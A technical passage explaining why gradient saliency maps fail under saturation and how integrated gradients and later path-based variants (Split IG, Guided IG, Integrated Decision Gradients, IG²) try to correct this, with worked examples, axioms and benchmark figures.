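# Integrated gradients, averaged reference inputs and decoys: correcting saliency maps, and where the corrections fail

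## Why can an important pixel have a gradient near zero?

A saliency map gives each input feature of a neural network a score that should show how much that feature matters to one particular prediction. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually look at the map as a second picture, bright where the scores are high. The purpose is to check what a prediction is based on. In an example from *DANCE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a network labels a tissue sample malignant, and the physician will want to know which parts of the image led to that label.

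The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when each pixel changes very slightly. A well-known fault of these maps is that a pixel can be essential to a prediction and still have a gradient near zero. Several groups have proposed corrections since 2016.

### The gradient map

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A last step called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

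pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here t is the class of interest and the sum runs over all classes. Many layers of weighted sums lie between the pixels and the logits, and most of them are followed by a simple nonlinear function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs.

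Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the idea of a gradient map from linear models. If the score of a class is S(x) = w·x + b, the size of the weight wᵢ measures how strongly pixel i affects the score. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of S at the image. So they scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. One backward pass computes the whole map.

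These maps do carry information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was fully supervised. The plain gradient is also still a standard point of comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, includes it among 13 methods for explaining current image networks.

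### Saturation

A network with a single input and a single ReLU is enough to produce the fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this one:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Below x = 1, the function is f(x) = x, with slope 1. Above x = 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the output stays at 1, with slope 0. If x = 0 means the feature is absent, increasing x to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient map would score the only feature in the network as irrelevant.

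An important pixel can have a gradient near zero because of saturation, which happens when the output flattens and leaves small gradients for features it depends on. Even a smooth function with no sharp corner can saturate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, while the gradient falls to 0.034.

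In both cases, the gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change to the current input. But a reader of a saliency map generally wants to know how much of the output is due to the feature's presence. Where the function is flat, the gradient is near zero even if the feature accounts for much of the output.

Deleting a feature and measuring the change in output is another way to test its importance. This works for f, whose output falls from 1 to 0, but it fails when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs that behaves like f applied to their sum. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1. The output falls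 to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested a much larger network than these toys: GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. It labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is fairly good evidence that the map was misleading, because a partly black image looks unnatural, which could explain a fall in the score but hardly a rise. It isn't quite proof, because pixels whose removal changes nothing may be redundant rather than irrelevant, as in the two-input network.

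To look for the flattening itself, they then took thirty random ImageNet images and multiplied all the pixels of each by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The softmax score of the top class flattened for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. At a fifth of their original brightness, most images therefore already had nearly the same score as at full brightness.

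How early the curve flattens depends on the network. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured logits instead of softmax scores along the path from a grey image to the original, and recorded the α at which the logit had made 90% of its rise. For three widely used image classifiers, the average α was 0.28 (Inception-v3), 0.38 (ResNet-50) and 0.49 (VGG-19). On average, then, the last 51% to 72% of the path, depending on the network, contributed only the final tenth of the rise.

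A flat curve does not mean that every pixel has a tiny gradient, though. By the chain rule, the slope of the output F as the image brightens from black is

dF/dα = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

with the gradients taken at the dimmed image. On the flat stretch this sum is near zero, and it can be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel. Miglani and colleagues found that the overall size of the logit's gradient spikes where the logit climbs and then stays well above zero after the logit has levelled off. A real gradient map is therefore seldom blank in the way the map for f is. It is more likely to be full of scores that have little to do with how the output got so high, which fits the camera photograph.

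An accurate network can still saturate, even though saturation hinders training. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize in their 2016 paper that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes). If they are right, gradient maps should be least reliable for the inputs farthest from that boundary.

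The effect is not confined to photographs, and its extent varies a lot:

- In a language model that predicts the next word, the same researchers scaled the numbers representing the preceding words, and nearly all of the twenty curves they drew turned flat near α = 1. When the model predicted "than" with a score of 0.53, the preceding word "more" had a gradient of −0.0009.
- In a network that screens molecules for drug activity, they saw flattening only between α = 0.9 and α = 1.
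- On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradients multiplied by pixel values did about as well as a method built to withstand saturation. They concluded that saturation is probably uncommon there.

The problem persists in newer architectures. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studies language models that overstate their confidence in their answers. It scores connections inside the network rather than input features, and sums gradients along a path because saturation can make a single gradient unreliable.

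### What softmax adds

Softmax can flatten an output all by itself. No probability can exceed 1, so once pₜ is close to 1 even a big increase in the logit barely moves it. Miglani and colleagues write out the derivative. The part that comes from the logit of class t is the gradient of that logit multiplied by pₜ(1 − pₜ). Including the logits of the other classes leaves the same factor in front:

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∇zₜ − r)

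where r is the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. The factor is 0.25 at pₜ = 0.5 and vanishes as pₜ nears 1. For the camera photograph, at 0.9938, it is about 0.006, some forty times smaller than at 0.5.

The evidence suggests that softmax alone does not explain the flat curves. In GoogLeNet, the scores before softmax flattened too. So did the activations (the intermediate numbers) of inner layers, which got close to their final values well before the image reached full brightness. Miglani and colleagues' curves involve no softmax. Some of the thirty softmax curves also levelled off well below 1, where softmax flattens them much less.

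The softmax factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the same for every pixel, so it dims the whole map without changing the order of the pixels, and rescaling the map for display removes its effect. Saturation inside the network can shrink one pixel's gradient without shrinking its neighbour's, and rescaling can't correct that. The softmax factor still matters when someone compares scores between images or adds up gradients from several versions of one image, because each image or version has its own factor.

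Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with a sigmoid, the counterpart of softmax for a single yes-or-no output. The logit is x₁ + x₂, and the output's rise above 0.5, its value when both inputs are 0, is divided between the two inputs. When x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is nearly 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of about 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output is again nearly 1, but each input gets about 0.25, so the share of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled.

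For this reason they recommend explaining the logit. Simonyan and colleagues had also preferred logits when they generated images typical of a class, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a pixel that raises every logit equally would get a high score without affecting the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each pixel's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained.

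### Three defects and a common pattern of repair

Lu and colleagues list saturation as one of three defects in gradient-based maps. Another is that the gradient scores each pixel in isolation. The derivative for one pixel holds all others fixed, so it can miss the joint effect of several pixels. In the two-input network, both inputs score 0, although together they account for the entire output. This problem can arise often in photographs, because edges and textures are patterns over many pixels.

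Gradient maps can also jump when the input barely changes. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph, then moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified each image correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They suspect these fluctuations cause much of the speckle in gradient maps, though they allow that scattered pixels might really be central to some predictions.

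The jumps are possible because a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear piece and changes abruptly where one piece meets the next. The function f has such a border at x = 1. Moving from 0.999 to 1.001 changes its output by 0.001 and its gradient from 1 to 0. An attacker can look for borders like this and alter the map while the prediction stays the same.

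The proposed corrections make several variants of the input, compute a map for each, and combine the maps into one. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "variations-and-aggregation" in their slides on *DANCE*. The plain gradient map is the special case in which the only variant is the input itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG) in 2016. IG varies the input along a line from a reference input, such as a black image that stands for "feature absent", to the actual input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from copies of the input with random noise added. Expected gradients vary the reference input as well, drawing it at random from a distribution, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains. Lu and colleagues create decoys, which are copies of the input with pixels changed in ways that leave the network's activations at a chosen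 layer almost the same. They score each pixel by its largest minus its smallest saliency value across the decoys.

A variant helps with saturation only if it samples points where the function still slopes. In the earlier example of f at x = 2, if we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every noisy copy stays above x = 1, where the gradient is 0, so the average gradient is practically 0 too. Averaging over points spread evenly from 0 to 2 works better because half of them lie below 1, where the gradient is 1.

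## How do integrated gradients use a reference input?

Integrated gradients (IG) average the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one. Let x be the actual input, x′ the reference and F the output to explain. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i, its signed share of the prediction, as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

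The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input. If the input is a photograph and the reference is black, the point at α = 0.5 is the photograph at half brightness. The integral is the average slope for feature i over all such points, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the change in feature i from the reference to the input. Their product is an amount of output, so if F is a probability, the attributions are amounts of probability, whereas a plain gradient is a rate of change.

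The distance factor comes from the chain rule, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains. As α increases, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which changes the output at that rate multiplied by the gradient.

### A worked example

Take the one-ReLU network from before, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and reference 0. To approximate the integral by hand, cut the line into four equal pieces and take the gradient at the midpoint of each:

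| α | x | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The mean gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output. The flat half of the line adds nothing here. In a real network, a flat part can add noise because its gradients are rarely exactly zero.

IG also handles the two-input network f(x₁ + x₂), where deleting either input left the output unchanged. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches 1 halfway, and the output stops rising. The output's slope with respect to each input is therefore 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. IG attributes 0.5 to each input, and these add up to the output of 1.

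For a deep network, a computer approximates the integral in the same way, computing one gradient per step. Sundararajan and colleagues use a sum that takes the gradient at the end of each step instead of the middle. With four steps, the gradients of f are taken at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The function has a corner at x = 1, where deep-learning software usually returns a slope of 0, so the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The attribution is therefore 0.5, half the correct value. With a hundred steps, it is 0.98.

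### Completeness

Nobody knows the correct attributions of a real network in advance, but their total is easy to find. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

and by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term turns each term into one feature's attribution, so

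Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, a property called completeness. This makes it easy to check whether the calculation used enough steps. If the computed attributions don't add up to this difference, it needs more. For f with four end-point steps, the total is 0.5 and the difference is 1, so four steps are too few.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Checking the total can miss errors, because pixel scores that are too high can offset others that are too low.

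Completeness also lets a reader treat each attribution as a share of the prediction, if the output at the reference is near zero. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

The proof needs some care because ReLU networks have corners, where the gradient is undefined. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed it was enough for F to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that it isn't. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

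Completeness has been proved under a stricter condition that common networks meet: a change in the input never changes the output by more than a fixed multiple of that change. The line from the reference input to the actual input must also not run along a corner of the function. For max(x₁, x₂), every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the corner where x₁ = x₂. The partial derivatives don't exist there, so IG is undefined.

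### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose IG by its axioms, the properties that they think any attribution method should have, because they didn't trust the available experiments. If the class score drops after someone alters the highest-scoring pixels, the reason may only be that the altered image looks unnatural. Besides completeness, they list these axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test for f at x = 2. IG passes because every unchanged feature has distance 0, which leaves the whole difference to the feature that changed.
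- **Dummy.** A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero. IG satisfies this because the feature's gradient is zero everywhere.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are wired.
- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
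- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

Implementation invariance separates IG from DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje built to withstand saturation. DeepLIFT also uses a reference, but it passes ratios of finite changes back through the layers instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not hold for such ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two small networks:

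A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B return the same number for every input. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores for A but 2 and −1 for B. In A, the input of the outer ReLU rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) and its output rises by 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is one half. In B, both rise by 1, so the ratio is 1. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend on where the network subtracts the 1.

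### Is the straight line the only choice?

A path method integrates gradients along any path from the reference to the input, multiplying each feature's gradient by the rate at which that feature changes. Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold for curved paths too, but the attributions depend on the path. For the product x₁x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that x₁ gets the area under the path and x₂ gets the area above it. A straight line gives each of them 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1.

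Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is still special. They borrowed a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how participants should divide the cost of a project. According to the theorem, only path methods satisfy those four axioms. They then offered a proof that IG's straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

They did allow for averages over several routes, such as the Shapley value. Computing it means switching the features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and averaging the results over every possible order. The Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms, but it can give different attributions from IG, for instance for min(x₁, x₂). An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! (factorial) orders, so in practice one can only sample a few.

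Both parts of the argument have counterexamples. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that the cost-sharing theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share, neither of which has to hold for neural networks. Their counterexample is the function x₁x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1, although x₂ ends where it began. This method satisfies the four axioms, but the theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and no average of those paths can give a negative attribution here.

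The symmetry argument fails because the axiom applies only to features with equal values. Lerma and Lucas constructed routes that are straight when two features start and end at the same values and curved in other cases. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler one for inputs between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

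Here γᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at time t, which runs from 0 to 1. Features that cover equal distances move together, so the method preserves symmetry. For x₁x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), however, this path attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while IG attributes 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, but it refutes the claim that the axioms leave no alternative.

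Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the cost-sharing part with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls while features move from the reference towards the input, no feature may get a negative attribution. This excludes the detour. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it leaves only averages of path methods whose routes never turn back, a family that includes both IG and the Shapley value. To single out IG, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need further axioms, and they give four sets that work:

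- **Symmetry and affine scale invariance**, if one considers only single routes that never turn back. Affine scale invariance means that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the network to match, leaves the attributions unchanged. The route must then keep the same shape for every input, so it can't be straight for some and curved for others.
- **Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.** Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Each feature's share must then be proportional to its value. For f(x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1), the shares are 0.75 and 0.25.
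- **Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity.** If one feature's slope never exceeds another's anywhere between the reference and the input, its attribution per unit of distance must not exceed the other's either. The rule also covers features of two different functions. For ReLU networks, one must add non-decreasing positivity or restate the rule without derivatives.
- **A rule for products of powers, and continuity.** For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero reference, IG gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to the powers. The Shapley value gives half to each. Continuity means that as polynomials approximate a function ever more closely, their attributions approach the function's own. This set applies to smooth (analytic) functions only.

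These results are only as convincing as the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network. In the journal version (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025), they also consider it unlikely that any single attribution method is best.

Sarpong and Commey object that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The set of axioms that includes symmetry does restrict the class, since it covers only single paths that never turn back. But in all four sets, the straight line follows from the axioms and is not assumed.

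*Interpretability*, a forum post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes another axiom for attribution between a network's layers. Under this axiom, if one rotates the coordinates so that a layer's activations lie along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit. The proof sketch uses the original form of the cost-sharing theorem, so it needs the same repair. A commenter on the post doubted that completeness is desirable, which would undercut most of these arguments.

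*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also takes an axiomatic approach, but the path comes from the user or a generative model. Its axioms determine the attribution formula once the path is fixed. They don't determine which path to use or where it starts.

### How much depends on the reference

Completeness holds for every reference, so it doesn't help in choosing one. In the running example with input 2, moving the reference from 0 to 1.5 puts the whole line on the flat part of f, where the gradient is 0, so the attribution is also 0. Completeness still holds because f(1.5) and f(2) are both 1, but IG now has the same fault as the plain gradient. With a reference of −1, the attribution is 2, because f(−1) = −1.

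With several features, the reference also affects how much credit each one gets. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). A reference of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5. A reference of (1, 0) gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, because only x₂ changes. Both results are correct, but they measure contributions to different changes, one from (0, 0) and the other from (1, 0). A saliency map is therefore hard to interpret unless its reader knows the reference.

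Any feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however the network uses it, because the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black reference, black pixels score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this for a photograph that the classifier Inception V4 correctly labels "killer whale". The map leaves out the black parts of the whale, which are most of the animal. A white reference would hide its white patches instead, and a reference of any other single colour would hide the pixels of that colour.

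The distance factor also lowers the attribution of pixels whose values are close to the reference. With a black reference and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of brightness 0.1 gets a ninth of the attribution of a pixel of brightness 0.9 with the same average slope, so part of the apparent importance in the map reflects only brightness.

In the article's more worrying medical example, a network has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. If the reference is a vector of zeros, a common choice, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 even if it is the reason the network predicts danger.

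### Missingness

Integrated gradients deliberately give zero credit to a feature at its reference value. If that value really means "absent", the feature should get no credit. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement as an axiom called missingness, and symmetric monotonicity includes it too. The killer whale is a problem because its black pixels are present but count as absent under the reference.

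In the game theory behind these methods, absence has a clear meaning because a game assigns a value to every group of players, so one can compare a group with and without a given player. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel and colour channel, so a pixel can't simply be left out. Setting a pixel to 0 makes it black, which is itself information, since a black pixel may be part of black fur or a night sky.

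Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a near-zero score that also conveys "a complete absence of signal". A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". If that picture were the reference, the attributions could reflect its features as well as the input's.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image as the reference input for image networks, partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges, though the paper notes that an image of random noise also lacks objects. For text, it suggests setting the vectors that represent the words to zero. No actual word has that vector, so the network never receives such an input in normal use. The paper defends the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents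 the extreme case of an unimportant word.

These conventions are sensible, but they depend on judgements about each kind of data, and the blood-sugar example shows how a convention can fail when applied to another kind. Drawing many references from the training data avoids relying on one value, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

The problem also arises inside a network. Apollo Research considered using each layer's average activation as its reference, but a layer's average output generally differs from its output for the average input, so the attributions would no longer add up from one layer to the next. A reference of zero can have the same effect, since a sigmoid turns an input of 0 into 0.5. In its post, Apollo Research defends IG as a decent method but acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the reference.

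## Does integrating along a path remove the effect of saturation?

Integrated gradients give every step along the path equal weight, whether the function is flat or steep there. This did no harm in the one-input network f because the gradient on the flat half was exactly 0.

With more features, the flat part can distort the map. Completeness does not prevent this, because it fixes only the total, in which large positive and negative scores can cancel. To see the effect, add two background pixels, x₁ and x₂, to f:

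F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₃) + 3x₁ − 3x₂

For the input (1, 1, 2) and a reference of zeros, the two background pixels brighten together, so their effects cancel at every point on the path. The output rises to 1 by the middle of the path and stays there. IG gives 1 to x₃, 3 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but half of each background score comes from the second half of the path, where the output is constant. Both background scores are arithmetically correct, since changing x₁ alone from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 3, but they are the largest in magnitude on the map even though the two pixels together contributed nothing to the output.

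### What the flat part contributes

To find out how much this matters in real networks, Miglani and colleagues cut the path at the point α* where the logit has made 90% of its rise. Their method, Split IG, computes the integral separately on each side:

Leftᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, from 0 to α*

Rightᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, from α* to 1

The two maps add up to the ordinary IG map. By completeness, the left scores sum to 90% of the change in output and the right scores to 10%. If the size of the scores followed the change in output, the right map would be faint.

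It was usually the stronger of the two. The researchers used 2,500 ImageNet images and three networks, with 200 steps per path. For Inception-v3, where the cut came on average at 0.28 of the path, the right map had about 2.5 times the norm of the left one (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores). Even with the cut at 99% of the rise, the ratio was 1.57 for Inception-v3, 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19. The other results are for the 90% cut:

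| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of right map ÷ norm of left map | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity, left and right | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, left and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, right and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness: left / right / full IG | 0.284 / 0.157 / 0.249 | 0.171 / 0.088 / 0.146 | 0.142 / 0.081 / 0.128 |
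| Sensitivity: left / right / full IG | 0.534 / 0.671 / 0.571 | 0.771 / 0.915 / 0.807 | 0.597 / 0.896 / 0.712 |

The length of the flat stretch explains only part of this, because in VGG-19 the cut falls almost exactly in the middle of the path. The individual gradients are smaller after the cut, so they must reinforce one another from step to step. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) observed in an example image that gradients at different points on the straight line tended to point in similar directions, so pixels irrelevant to the prediction kept accumulating attribution.

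A cosine similarity of 1 means two maps are proportional, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The left and right maps are therefore quite different, and the full IG map looks more like the right one.

To test faithfulness, Miglani and colleagues replaced pixels with the reference value, once starting with the highest-scoring and once with the lowest-scoring, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. The left map's area is 11% to 17% larger than full IG's, which is a modest gain, and ablation tests have weaknesses of their own. The right map's area is well above zero, so the flat part carries some information about which pixels matter.

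Sensitivity is the largest change in the map among ten slightly altered copies of the image, relative to the size of the map. Cutting off the flat part of the path lowers sensitivity by 5% to 16%, but the left map still changes by more than half its size.

These figures are all for logits. The flat stretch can have more or less influence on the attributions for a softmax probability, because the probability's gradient includes the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ), which varies along the path. This factor removes much of the flat stretch's influence if the probability levels off near 1, but gives that stretch more weight relative to the rise if the probability levels off near 0.5.

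### Cutting, rerouting and reweighting

Miglani and colleagues suggested comparing the full IG map with the left map, which later papers call Left-IG. In the three-pixel example, 90% of the rise is complete at α = 0.45, where the scores are 0.9 for x₃ and ±1.35 for the background pixels. The object pixel's score is now two thirds the size of a background pixel's, up from one third, but it still doesn't rank first because the background scores also cancel each other on the steep half.

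The cut changes which image the map explains. Substituting α = βα* in the integral shows that Left-IG is exactly ordinary IG applied to the image at the cut. For Inception-v3, that image has on average 28% of the original's contrast. The attributions also add up to only 90% of the change in output, and a different threshold could have been chosen.

In Guided IG, Kapishnikov and colleagues changed the path. It starts at the reference, and each step has three parts:

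1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, find the tenth with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.

A pixel gains attribution only while its value changes along the path, so the method changes each pixel, where possible, when its gradient is small. This works only if the gradients vary from one point in input space to another. In the three-pixel example, the background gradients are 3 and −3 everywhere, so every path gives the same scores.

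On photographs, Guided IG matched human outlines of the labelled objects better than IG did. For an Inception network, it scored 0.712 and IG scored 0.655, where 0.5 is chance. On retina scans for diabetic eye disease, Guided IG scored only 0.619, compared with 0.833 for IG and 0.643 for a simple edge detector. Forcing its path to touch IG's straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. The path can evidently stray into regions where the gradients are misleading, and the method includes no rule for choosing the number of anchor points.

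Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require human outlines. They added up each pixel's attributions around a closed loop of images, a sum that averages to zero over all possible loops. Guided IG's squared error relative to zero was about a quarter of IG's. But Guided IG aims for small scores at every step, so a low error is partly built in.

Guided IG keeps completeness, but its path depends on the network and the image, so two maps may differ because their paths differ. Linearity no longer holds in general. Guided IG also has to compute its steps one after another, whereas ordinary IG can compute them all at once.

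Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, went back to the straight line and weighted each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

A point where the output is flat now contributes nothing, a property that Walker and colleagues propose as a new axiom for path methods. But the method loses completeness. For f with input 2 and reference 0, dF/dα is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2, although the output rises by only 1. In general, the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dα)², so doubling the network's output quadruples them. Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps completeness and linearity as long as the output never falls, but f is a counterexample because its output never falls along this path. The scores can still rank pixels, but they are no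 longer shares of the prediction.

An attribution method can give the flat part of the path no weight and still produce attributions that add up to the total change in output. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from a formula that divides each step's change in output among the features using weights that add up to 1, so a step where the output doesn't change adds nothing to any feature's attribution.

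Walker and colleagues also changed where the steps fall. They first measure the output at evenly spaced points, then place more gradient steps where it rises. In one example, 31 of 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the full method beat IG, Left-IG and Guided IG in all twelve comparisons. In a deletion test on ResNet-101, where lower is better, it scored 0.108, against 0.181 for IG, 0.148 for Left-IG and 0.155 for Guided IG. The weighting accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison using an insertion test, where higher is better, weighting alone raised the score from 0.513 to 0.546, and the new placement of steps raised it further to 0.586.

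*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces both the path and the reference. The method takes an example of another class, such as a 6 when the input is a handwritten 5. Starting from the input, it changes the image step by step, following the gradient that brings the network's internal representation closer to that of the 6. The resulting images form the path, and the last one is the reference.

They illustrate the difference with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the larger term, so IG gives x₂ no credit. The new path ends at (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. That seems reasonable, since x₂ would keep the output at 2 if x₁ were set to 0. But this credit is for the change from (0, 1) to (3, 3), not the change from (0, 0) to (3, 3).

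On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with human annotations, against 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.115, against 0.205 for IG. Expected gradients, which follow straight lines from reference images drawn from data, scored 0.116, so at least on that test, a better reference did just as well without a special path.

IG² gives up a reference with a clear meaning. The attributions describe the difference between the input and an optimised image, and that image depends on the network, the chosen example and the step size. Zhuo and Ge argue that the image stays close to real data, but acknowledge that the search for it follows the procedure of an adversarial attack, without the usual limit on the size of the change. A reader would have to inspect the reference to know what the input is being compared with.

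Researchers have proposed more paths since then. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists about ten. One of them, Blur IG, gradually sharpens a blurred image. Others are random, and some pass through the latent space of a generative model, which keeps the intermediate images realistic.

### The same correction inside a network

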